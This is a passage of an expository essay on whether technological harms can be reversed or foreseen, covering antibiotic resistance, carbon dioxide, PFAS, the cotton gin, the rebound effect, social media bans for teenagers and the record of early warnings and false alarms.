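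Evolution can also shrink *s* while the drug is out of use. A second mutation elsewhere in the genome, called a compensatory mutation, may repair the damage the resistance mutation did to the cell without removing the resistance. Andersson and Hughes report that in experiments on *Salmonella*, compensation was much more common than a return to the original gene, partly because many different changes can compensate for a mutation but only one exact change undoes it. Once bacteria have compensated, they have little to gain from losing their resistance.

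Some resistance genes do little harm to bacteria without the antibiotic, even from the start, because they are active only when it is present. One set of genes protects *Staphylococcus aureus* against vancomycin, a drug of last resort. It slows the bacterium's growth by 20% to 38% when active, but by no more than 0.3% when the drug is absent.

### What happened when doctors cut back

Finland is the best-known success in reversing antibiotic resistance. In the early 1990s, its authorities urged doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, a class of antibiotics that includes erythromycin. Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, reported that use fell from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992 and stayed low. The share of streptococci from throats and wounds that were resistant to erythromycin fell from 16.5%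 in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996.

In a much less successful Swedish experiment, doctors in Kronoberg County cut their use of trimethoprim, a drug for urinary infections, by 85% for two years from October 2004. Martin Sundqvist and colleagues reported in 2010 that resistance in *E. coli* had hardly changed. They calculated that lowering resistance from 12% to about 8% would take 12 years of the same reduced use.

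This resistance put the bacteria at very little disadvantage, and other drugs kept giving them an advantage. In *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2010), Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues found that 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin. When doctors prescribed ampicillin, these bacteria survived and kept their trimethoprim resistance.

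Finland's success may not have come from anything the Finns did differently from the Swedes. Andersson and Hughes note that a later analysis attributed the decline in resistance to one strain of streptococcus replacing another, perhaps for reasons unrelated to prescribing. Resistance to trimethoprim also kept rising in Finland after doctors stopped using it, because the resistance gene sat on a piece of DNA that can move between plasmids and chromosomes, according to *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element*.

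Farms provide better evidence that reversal is possible. Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic used in chickens, in 1995, and resistance in one species of gut bacteria fell from about 75% to below 5% within a few years (Pennings, 2026, *Drug resistance reversal*). In China, resistance to colistin in *E. coli* from pigs fell from nearly 50% in 2015 to below 5% in 2018. China banned the drug for pigs in 2017, though the decline had started earlier.

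In Britain, by contrast, doctors cut sulfonamide prescriptions by 98% during the 1990s, but resistance in *E. coli* was still high in 2004. At least one plasmid carrying the resistance helped the bacteria grow. Pennings chose mostly successful cases and warns that failed attempts may go unpublished, so her examples show that resistance can fall but not how often it does.

Withdrawing antibiotics completely would be a disaster, because people would die of infections that the drugs still cure. Moderate cuts would probably bring only modest gains. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) estimates from comparisons between countries that 10% less antibiotic use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. Naghavi and colleagues estimate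 that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Many of the people who would benefit now get too few antibiotics.

### Carbon dioxide: a very large stock

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature while trying to explain the ice ages. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off. He concluded that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 5°C to 6°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, now estimates about 3°C.

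Arrhenius knew that burning coal added carbon dioxide to the air, but he was wrong to expect that the change would take centuries and that the milder climate would be welcome. The air now contains over 50% more carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation.

Warming from carbon dioxide lasts long after emissions stop, whereas most air pollution clears soon after its source stops. For their 2009 paper, "Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions", Susan Solomon and three colleagues ran a climate model in which emissions grew for some decades and then stopped completely. A thousand years later in the model, about 40% of the peak increase in carbon dioxide was still in the air, and the temperature had barely fallen.

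After emissions stop, two effects of the ocean on surface temperature nearly cancel out. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which weakens the warming. But the cold deep ocean has also been absorbing heat, which has kept the surface cooler than it would otherwise be. As the deep water warms, it absorbs less heat, and this cooling effect weakens.

Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 models in 2020 and found that, fifty years after emissions stopped, the change in temperature ranged from a fall of 0.36°C to a rise of 0.29°C. On the central estimate, warming stops roughly when emissions do, but the warming that has already happened persists. That persistence is sometimes misread to mean that much more warming is already inevitable.

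To cool the planet again, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air faster than they add it. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that each 0.1°C of cooling would require removing about 220 billion tonnes, or five years of present emissions. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, people remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests, which can burn down. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, remove only 1.3 million tonnes a year, and at that rate 0.1°C of cooling would take about 170,000 years.

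Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air are expensive because the gas makes up only about one in 2,300 molecules of air. Fans must push huge volumes of air past a chemical that binds the gas, and heat must then release the gas for burial. Mammoth, a plant that the Swiss company Climeworks opened in Iceland in 2024, is designed to capture 36,000 tonnes a year, and Stratos, a plant in Texas, is designed to capture 500,000.

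Buyers in 2025 typically paid several hundred dollars or more for each tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the air. Researchers at ETH Zurich estimated in 2024 that the cost might fall to between $230 and $540 a tonne by 2050. At $300 a tonne, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would cost $66 trillion, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year.

Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air also lowers the amount there by less than a tonne, because the ocean and land release some of the carbon they had absorbed as the concentration falls. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues found in 2021 that removing a tonne lowers the concentration by less than adding a tonne raises it. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued in 2024 that the world may need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes just in case the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

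Some damage would remain even if the temperature came back down, because glacier ice takes centuries to build up. Lilian Schuster and colleagues (2025) simulated a world that warms by 3°C and then cools to 1.5°C of warming by 2300. In 2500, its glaciers had still lost 11% more ice than those in a world that never went above 1.5°C.

The stock of carbon dioxide grew so large because for most of the twentieth century nothing could replace coal, oil and gas at a similar price. Burning fossil fuels inevitably produces carbon dioxide, whereas lead was only an additive and CFCs were a minor component of refrigerators. Solar and wind power now often generate electricity more cheaply than new coal plants. Fossil fuels are harder to replace in steel, cement and long flights, and they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Their carbon dioxide emissions reached a record of about 38 billion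 tonnes in 2025.

### PFAS: a little, everywhere

The first well-known PFAS came out of research on refrigerants. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at Du Pont, was working on new gases of the kind Midgley had invented when he found a slippery white solid in one of his cylinders. Du Pont later sold it as Teflon.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) contain carbon-fluorine bonds, the strongest single bonds that carbon forms in ordinary organic chemistry. In a typical PFAS molecule, the fluorine atoms also surround the carbon chain and shield it from chemical attack. PFAS repel water and grease and resist heat, and hardly any microbes can digest them. Manufacturers used PFAS in pans, raincoats, food packaging and firefighting foam because the chemicals last, and they accumulate in the environment for the same reason.

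"The Devil They Knew" (2023), a study of internal industry documents by Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff, shows that PFAS manufacturers knew of dangers long before the public did. In 1961 Du Pont's head of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 a laboratory that Du Pont funded had found PFOA, a PFAS used to make Teflon, highly toxic when inhaled.

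In 1980 Du Pont and 3M, which supplied the PFOA, learned that two of eight pregnant workers exposed to it had babies with birth defects. Du Pont did not publish this, and in a company memo the next year it denied knowing of any evidence that PFOA caused birth defects.

Two cases in eight are alarming but prove little, and a later investigation found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects. That investigation followed a lawsuit by farmers and residents near Du Pont's plant in West Virginia. The settlement paid for three epidemiologists to study about 69,000 people who had drunk contaminated water, and by 2012 they had found probable links to six other conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. As at Minamata, the company had the best information and the strongest reason to keep it private.

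Phasing out PFAS has worked for the few that governments and companies singled out. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, an ingredient in its Scotchgard stain repellent, and an international treaty restricted PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. Between 1999 and 2018, average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% and PFOA levels by more than 70%.

But there are thousands of PFAS, and manufacturers often replaced a banned one with a similar one. Du Pont's substitute for PFOA, called GenX, later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina. Repairing the ozone layer has also added to the problem, since some of the HFOs now replacing older refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very small PFAS that ordinary filters remove little of.

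Regulators have therefore begun to treat PFAS as a group. In 2023, five European countries proposed an EU ban on more than 10,000 PFAS, with exemptions for uses that have no good alternative, and the EU's chemicals agency has been assessing the proposal since. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026. The United States set its first national limits for PFAS in drinking water in 2024, including 4 nanograms per litre each for PFOA and PFOS. A year later, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would drop the limits for several other PFAS and give water companies until 2031 to meet those for PFOA and PFOS.

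Water companies can catch PFAS with activated carbon, special resins or very fine membranes, but this moves the chemicals into a filter that someone must bury or burn. Incinerators must reach roughly 1,000°C or more to break the chemicals' bonds, and incomplete burning can release smaller fluorinated compounds. A newer method heats contaminated water above 374°C under enough pressure that it is neither liquid nor gas, then uses oxygen to destroy the PFAS. In 2022 Brittany Trang and colleagues broke down PFOA and similar compounds at about 100°C with common chemicals, but their method does not work on PFOS.

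All these methods work best on concentrated waste, and most PFAS in the environment are extremely dilute. A 2023 study for the state of Minnesota found that a pound of PFAS costs $50 to $1,000 to buy, and $2.7 million to $18 million to remove from municipal wastewater and destroy. The engineer Alison Ling calculated in 2024 that removing PFAS from the environment as fast as people release them would cost more than global GDP.

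Cleaning up PFAS would cost much less if new releases stopped. In 2025 the Forever Lobbying Project, a group of European journalists, estimated that Europe would pay about €95 billion over twenty years to clean up the best-known older PFAS if emissions stopped at once. It put the cost at about €2 trillion if emissions continued and the clean-up also covered newer PFAS.

Protecting people from PFAS doesn't require purifying the whole planet. Ian Cousins and colleagues reported in 2022 that rain even in Tibet contained more PFOA than the safe level given in a US health advisory that year. But the concentration was far below the later legal limit for drinking water. Cleanup is most urgent near factories, airports and military bases, where levels can be thousands of times higher.

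### Three barriers compared

If people stopped using antibiotics, emitting carbon dioxide and releasing PFAS tomorrow, PFAS levels in most people's blood would fall within years, but polluted groundwater would stay polluted for generations. The planet would stop warming, but temperatures would stay high. Some kinds of antibiotic resistance would fade and others would persist, and patients would die of infections that antibiotics could have treated.

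More money would help with each problem in a different way. Carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the air, so a machine that removes it in Iceland can offset emissions from a chimney in India, but the difficulty is building enough machines. Each well contaminated with PFAS needs separate work, though a filter on a tap protects a family even if the nearby river remains polluted. Money can also pay for new antibiotics, some of which researchers now look for with AI, but each new drug again favours the bacteria that survive it.

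Resistance can also return after a successful reversal, unlike carbon dioxide stored securely underground or PFAS that have broken down completely. A few resistant bacteria remained in Denmark's chickens after the ban on avoparcin, and they would multiply again if farmers resumed using it.

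## What happens when the harm comes from how people respond to a technology?

Lead, carbon dioxide and PFAS do harm through their chemistry, but a technology can also do harm by changing what people find profitable, affordable or hard to refuse. The cotton gin made slavery more profitable in the American South, and more efficient furnaces raised Britain's use of coal. Social media may have made teenagers more depressed, including some who don't use it. Such effects can't be removed with a filter, and banning the technology is not always the best way to stop them.

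### The cotton gin

Upland cotton, the only kind that grew well across most of the American South, has sticky seeds that cling to the fibre. A worker needed about a day to clean one pound by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney, a recent Yale graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, built a cotton gin, a machine whose wire teeth pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With a small hand-cranked gin, one worker could clean about 50 pounds a day. Whitney wrote to his father that the gin would cut the labour to a fiftieth without putting anyone out of business.

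The cotton gin reduced the labour needed to clean cotton, which raised the demand for labour in every other part of cotton production. A worker might pick 30 pounds of cotton in a day, about 10 pounds of it fibre. Cleaning that fibre by hand took ten more days, so cotton was rarely worth growing for sale. With a gin, it took a fifth of a day. Planting, hoeing and picking still had to be done by hand, and planters forced enslaved people to do this work. American cotton output rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860.

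Census takers counted about 698,000 enslaved people in 1790 and 3.95 million in 1860. The cotton gin did not cause all of that growth. The enslaved population was already growing through births before the gin was invented in 1793, and births still account for most of the increase after that, since Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. The gin had more effect on where enslaved people lived and what owners would pay for them. Traders and migrating planters forced about a million people out of older states such as Virginia and into the new cotton lands, often separating families. The price of a young male field worker in New Orleans roughly tripled between 1800 and 1860. Virginian owners with worn-out tobacco fields could make money by selling people south, which gave them a reason to defend slavery.

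Few historians would now say simply that slavery was dying out until Whitney revived it, as older textbooks taught. In 1787, six years before the gin, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out of the union if the Constitution banned the slave trade. Angela Lakwete showed in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) that planters were using older roller gins and that several mechanics were improving them, which suggests that someone else would soon have solved the problem. The cotton boom also depended on British spinning mills to buy the crop and on land that the United States took from the Creek, Choctaw and other nations.

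The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount of cotton a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and they attributed most of the increase to better varieties of cotton. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to torture. Slavery also expanded during these decades in Cuba and Brazil, to grow sugar and coffee, which don't require a cotton gin.

Nobody can soundly estimate what percentage of the cotton boom was due to the gin. The boom would have been far smaller without any one of the gin, the mills or the land, so most of it could be attributed to each of them, and the shares would add up to well over 100%.

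Americans ended slavery but kept the cotton gin, which farmers still use today. Ending slavery took a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and a constitutional amendment in 1865. The government did little to repair the harm to the people who had been enslaved. In 1862 Congress paid slaveholders in Washington up to $300 for each person they had to free. After the war, President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land that the army had set aside for freed families to its former owners.

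### Jevons and the rebound effect

The English economist William Stanley Jevons saw a similar pattern in fuel. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that better engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal faster, though many people in the 1860s hoped they would make it last longer. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use had grown tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Cheaper iron had attracted more buyers, and the ironmasters had built more furnaces.

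Economists now call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The size of the rebound effect depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand, *e*. Suppose a driver who covers 10,000 km a year on 1,000 litres of petrol buys a car that goes twice as far on a litre. If she drove the same distance, she would save 500 litres a year. But each kilometre now costs her half as much in fuel, so with a constant elasticity she drives 2ᵉ times as far. Since each kilometre takes half the fuel, her fuel use is multiplied by 2ᵉ ÷ 2.

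With an elasticity of 0.3, she drives about 12,300 km and burns 616 litres, or 62% of what she used before. She saves 384 litres instead of 500, a rebound of 23%. With an elasticity of 1.2, she drives almost 23,000 km and burns 1,149 litres, 15% more than with the old car and a rebound of 130%. Any elasticity above 1 increases fuel use, a result economists call backfire.

Real drivers are closer to the first case. Most estimates for car travel put the rebound between 10% and 30%, partly because petrol is only one cost of driving and people have limited time to drive. Demand also weakens as people get enough of something. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2012 that the elasticity of demand for lighting in Britain was about 1.7 at its height in the nineteenth century, when most homes were dim, and had fallen to about 0.6 by the early 2000s. Jevons could therefore be right about Victorian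 iron even if his argument doesn't hold for a household that buys LED bulbs.

The driver's own behaviour is only part of the effect. She may spend the money she saves on a flight. If millions of drivers buy less petrol, its price falls and other people burn more. Cheaper energy can also make the economy grow faster. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2013 that these effects combined were unlikely to cancel more than 60% of the energy savings. In 2021 Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and concluded that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half. Anne Berner and colleagues (2022) estimated the rebound at between 78% and 101% after two years in the United States and four European countries, which would leave little or no saving.

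The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency gain. Some researchers model the economy, and their answer depends on how easily firms in the model can swap energy for labour and machines. Berner's team instead used statistics to pick out past changes in energy use that neither prices nor growth explained, and counted those as efficiency gains. If some of those changes had another cause, the estimate is wrong. More than half seems a reasonable working figure, but the evidence does not show that efficiency is useless.

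Rebound also has some benefits, since a family that heats its home properly for the first time is better off. A government that wants the whole fuel saving can get it by taxing fuel. If a tax doubled the price of petrol just as a driver's new car halved the petrol she used per kilometre, each kilometre would cost her the same as before, and she would have no reason to drive further. But her driving would be no cheaper, so such taxes are unpopular unless the government returns the money in some other way.

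### Does social media harm the young?

Rates of depression and self-harm among American teenagers have risen since about 2012, as smartphones and social media spread. Many other things changed in those years, so the rise is hard to attribute to any one cause, a problem Merton described. The best evidence comes from the way Facebook expanded. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another, until it admitted the general public in September 2006.

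*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health. The researchers compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to depression in about 27% of students instead of 25%. Students who lived off campus, and so missed more of campus social life, did worse than others. Facebook also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking. The researchers concluded that students were comparing their own lives with the ones they saw on the site. However, the version of Facebook they studied had no news feed, and its users were college students, not children.

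Other researchers have paid people to stay off social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 American election. The researchers offered about a quarter of some 35,000 adult users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention produces a gain of 0.27. Phone records also showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of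 putting the phone away.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media, together with the loss of unsupervised play, are a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. He wants no smartphones before 14 and no social media before 16. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book for *Nature*, replied that he had mistaken correlation for cause. The correlations are also weak. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of reviews have found only small associations.

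Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects in experiments do not refute Haidt, because the experiments measure something else. They test quitting after years of use, when Haidt's claim is about joining. They last weeks instead of years. And they take one person off social media while her friends stay on:

effect of leaving alone = her mood if only she leaves − her mood if everyone stays

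effect of leaving together = her mood if everyone leaves − her mood if everyone stays

A girl who quits social media on her own may still have friends who show her posts and make their plans online without her. Felton compares her to the one person who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. In a 2023 study of American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while others kept it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up.

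Felton's argument answers an objection to Haidt but doesn't show that Haidt is right, and Felton accepts that economic troubles may also have harmed teenagers. The Facebook study comes closest to the right test, because whole colleges joined Facebook at once. It estimates, on what it calls relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would be a serious harm, but other causes would account for most of the rise.

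### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that break the rule face fines, but children and parents do not. The rule tests the effects of withdrawal by a whole age group while everyone else keeps using the platforms.

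Within days the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, although Australia has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. Many children had several accounts, and some could open another. A survey by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives a better picture. *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% about three months after it began. The share who used such platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

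Most of the children who stayed on the platforms needed little trickery to do so. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age incorrectly. Some had claimed to be 16 or older, but few used technical workarounds such as a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used the same method as the Welsh vaccine study, comparing teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it. They found no detectable difference in social media use, and more than 85% of the under-16s in their sample were still on restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account. However, the team chose the sample size, 408 participants, to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use,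 so the study could miss smaller but still substantial differences. A comparison at the age limit also cannot capture Felton's group effect, because 15- and 16-year-olds may share classrooms and friends.

The regulator found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. About two-thirds of the children said the rule had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. This is weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps, since most of the children had not left. The rule may also have had side effects. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

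Supporters say it is too early to judge. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, compares the rule to speed limits, which make roads safer even though some people speed. CNA's *85% of kids in Australia still using social media* (2026), a commentary by a Brisbane academic, likens it to Britain's ban on ever selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, which aims at the next generation more than at today's smokers. The share of children who said most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, which gives supporters some support. That belief matters if teenagers stay mainly because their friends do. But the regulator warns that publicity about the law may have caused the shift, and it may not last if the accounts stay open.

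Whether they do will depend on enforcement. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The maximum fine has doubled to A$99 million, and the government is preparing a lawsuit. Deutschlandfunk's *Social Media-Verbot* (2026) reports that Meta blocked more than 1.5 million accounts in the first year. Reddit and a libertarian group have asked Australia's highest court to strike down the law, arguing that it restricts political speech. The judges heard the case in early November 2026 and have yet to rule, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*.

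Other governments acted before the results were known. In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates banned social media for children under 15 (Tusing 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*), and Canada and Britain announced bans for those under 16. Britain's should start by spring 2027. Greece has passed a ban for under-15s that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar French law in August (The Tribune, *Greece passes social media ban for children under 15*). The European Union is planning common rules and has made countries wait another year before passing their own (stol.it, *Meta sperrte in Australien 1,5 Millionen Teenager-Konten*).

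### Harder to trace than a pollutant

Clair Patterson could measure lead in seawater and snow, and doctors could measure it in a child's blood, but nobody can measure social comparison in a physical sample. Researchers depend on what people say about their own moods, and they need a control group that the technology has not reached. Such groups have become rare because a new app can reach teenagers everywhere within months, whereas Facebook took more than two years to spread through the colleges. Unlike lead, the product also keeps changing, so a careful study of Facebook in 2005 may not apply to TikTok in 2026.

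These harms are also hard to undo because people want what causes them. Planters wanted the profits, drivers want cheaper journeys, and teenagers want to be where their friends are. By contrast, someone who drinks polluted water gains nothing from the pollution and will welcome a cleanup. A ban on social media has to work against the wishes of the people it is meant to help, who can open a new account in minutes.

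Harms that come from how people respond to a technology are easier to reverse in one respect, because a government can leave the technology in place and change the rules or prices around it, as Americans did when they abolished slavery and kept the cotton gin. But the government has to keep those measures in force. If it repealed a fuel tax that had discouraged extra driving, people with efficient cars would soon drive further again.

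## Can harmful side effects be foreseen?

Someone warned about most of the harms described so far. Alice Hamilton warned about lead in petrol, Alexander Fleming about resistant bacteria, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland about CFCs. But a list of warnings that came true leaves out those that did not, so it does not show that people can reliably foresee side effects and just fail to listen. We also need to ask whether people at the time could have told each warning from a false alarm, and whether those in charge acted on it.

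### Warnings that came true

The best-known collection of early warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. The second adds 20 more, including leaded petrol and Minamata (IISD, 2013). For the first volume, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do (European Environment Agency, *Twelve late lessons*).

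Action usually came decades after the first warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Researchers linked DES, a synthetic hormone, to cancer in animals in 1938, but doctors kept giving it to pregnant women until 1971, when a rare cancer appeared in some of their daughters. Action on CFCs came faster, with the Montreal Protocol following the first warning by 13 years.

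The editors chose these cases because they had ended badly. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that every case in the first volume is a "false negative", something that governments and others regarded as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. It also says that most of the authors had been closely involved in the subjects they wrote about. The collection is good evidence that authorities have ignored sound warnings, but it can't show how often warnings are sound.

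### What a warning is worth

Suppose companies launch 1,000 new products and 10% of them are harmful. Critics warn about 80% of the harmful products and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Nobody warned** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance that a product is harmful, given that someone warned about it, is

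(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

These critics flag most of the harmful products, and fewer than 3% of the products they don't flag are harmful. Yet more than two-thirds of their warnings are false, because harmless products outnumber harmful ones by nine to one.

If 100 of 1,000 new products turn out to be harmful, critics might have warned about 80 of those and 180 of the harmless ones. A historian who later studies only the harmful products will see the 80 correct warnings and none of the false alarms, and may wonder how the authorities could have been so blind. But the authorities had 260 warnings and didn't know which 80 were right. The historian would see the same 80 warnings whatever the false-alarm rate, but the rate matters a great deal to the authorities. If critics had raised false alarms about only 5% of the harmless products, 64% of their warnings would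 have been right, compared with 15% if they had raised false alarms about half of them.

Whether a 31% chance of harm is high enough to act on depends on what would be lost by acting and by waiting. This question is the main dispute over the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators should not wait for proof before acting against a serious danger.

Knowing how things turned out also changes how people judge the evidence. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others read the same information but learned that a flood had since happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

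In hindsight, people tend to remember only the part of a warning that came true. They credit Svante Arrhenius with foreseeing global warming but forget that he expected it to be slow and welcome. Sometimes the newest research was misleading. Scientists were lowering their forecasts of ozone loss just before the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole.

### Counting the false alarms

The agency's first volume left out false alarms. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest some but got no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases in which someone claimed that the authorities had overreacted.

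The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (defined as 67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. They classed 28 of the others as real risks, including acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, and judged the evidence on another 32 unsettled. In 11 cases, nobody had regulated anything. In the remaining 13, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or regulators had faced a choice between two risks.

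Of the four false alarms, the American swine flu campaign of 1976 did the most harm. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the outbreak fitted several theories about when the next big epidemic was due. Experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an official committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

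About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government stopped the campaign in December, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

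The other three did less damage. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that most scientists now think is irrelevant to humans. American regulators were also slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs, although reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.

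The figure of four out of 88 depends heavily on the criteria. Hansen and Tickner had published an earlier version of the study with a third researcher. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that this version classed many uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. The 28 "real risks" in the later chapter include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as safe.

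It is also much harder to show that a product is safe than to suspect it of harm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If the standard of proof is that high, very few alarms will count as false. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could sort it themselves.

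The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, raised a different objection in an article on the Cambridge Network website, which was that under this definition a campaigners' alarm cannot be false unless a government acts on it. The definition may be reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but it leaves out much that matters for judging foresight. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner put it among the 11 unregulated alarms because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Many British parents nevertheless refused it for their children.

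Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their cases are famous controversies that critics of regulation had written about. The calculation above requires a count of all harmless products, with and without warnings, and nobody has that count.

When a warning is issued, a mechanism that others can test seems a good sign that it is right, though not an infallible one. Molina and Rowland described a mechanism step by step, so other scientists could check it, and within a few years researchers had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, as the theory required. The swine flu warning relied instead on supposed cycles in the timing of epidemics. The saccharin experiments were also testable, but their results held for rats and not for humans.

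### The record of technology forecasts

Researchers have scored forecasts of technology more systematically than warnings of harm. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as successful if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

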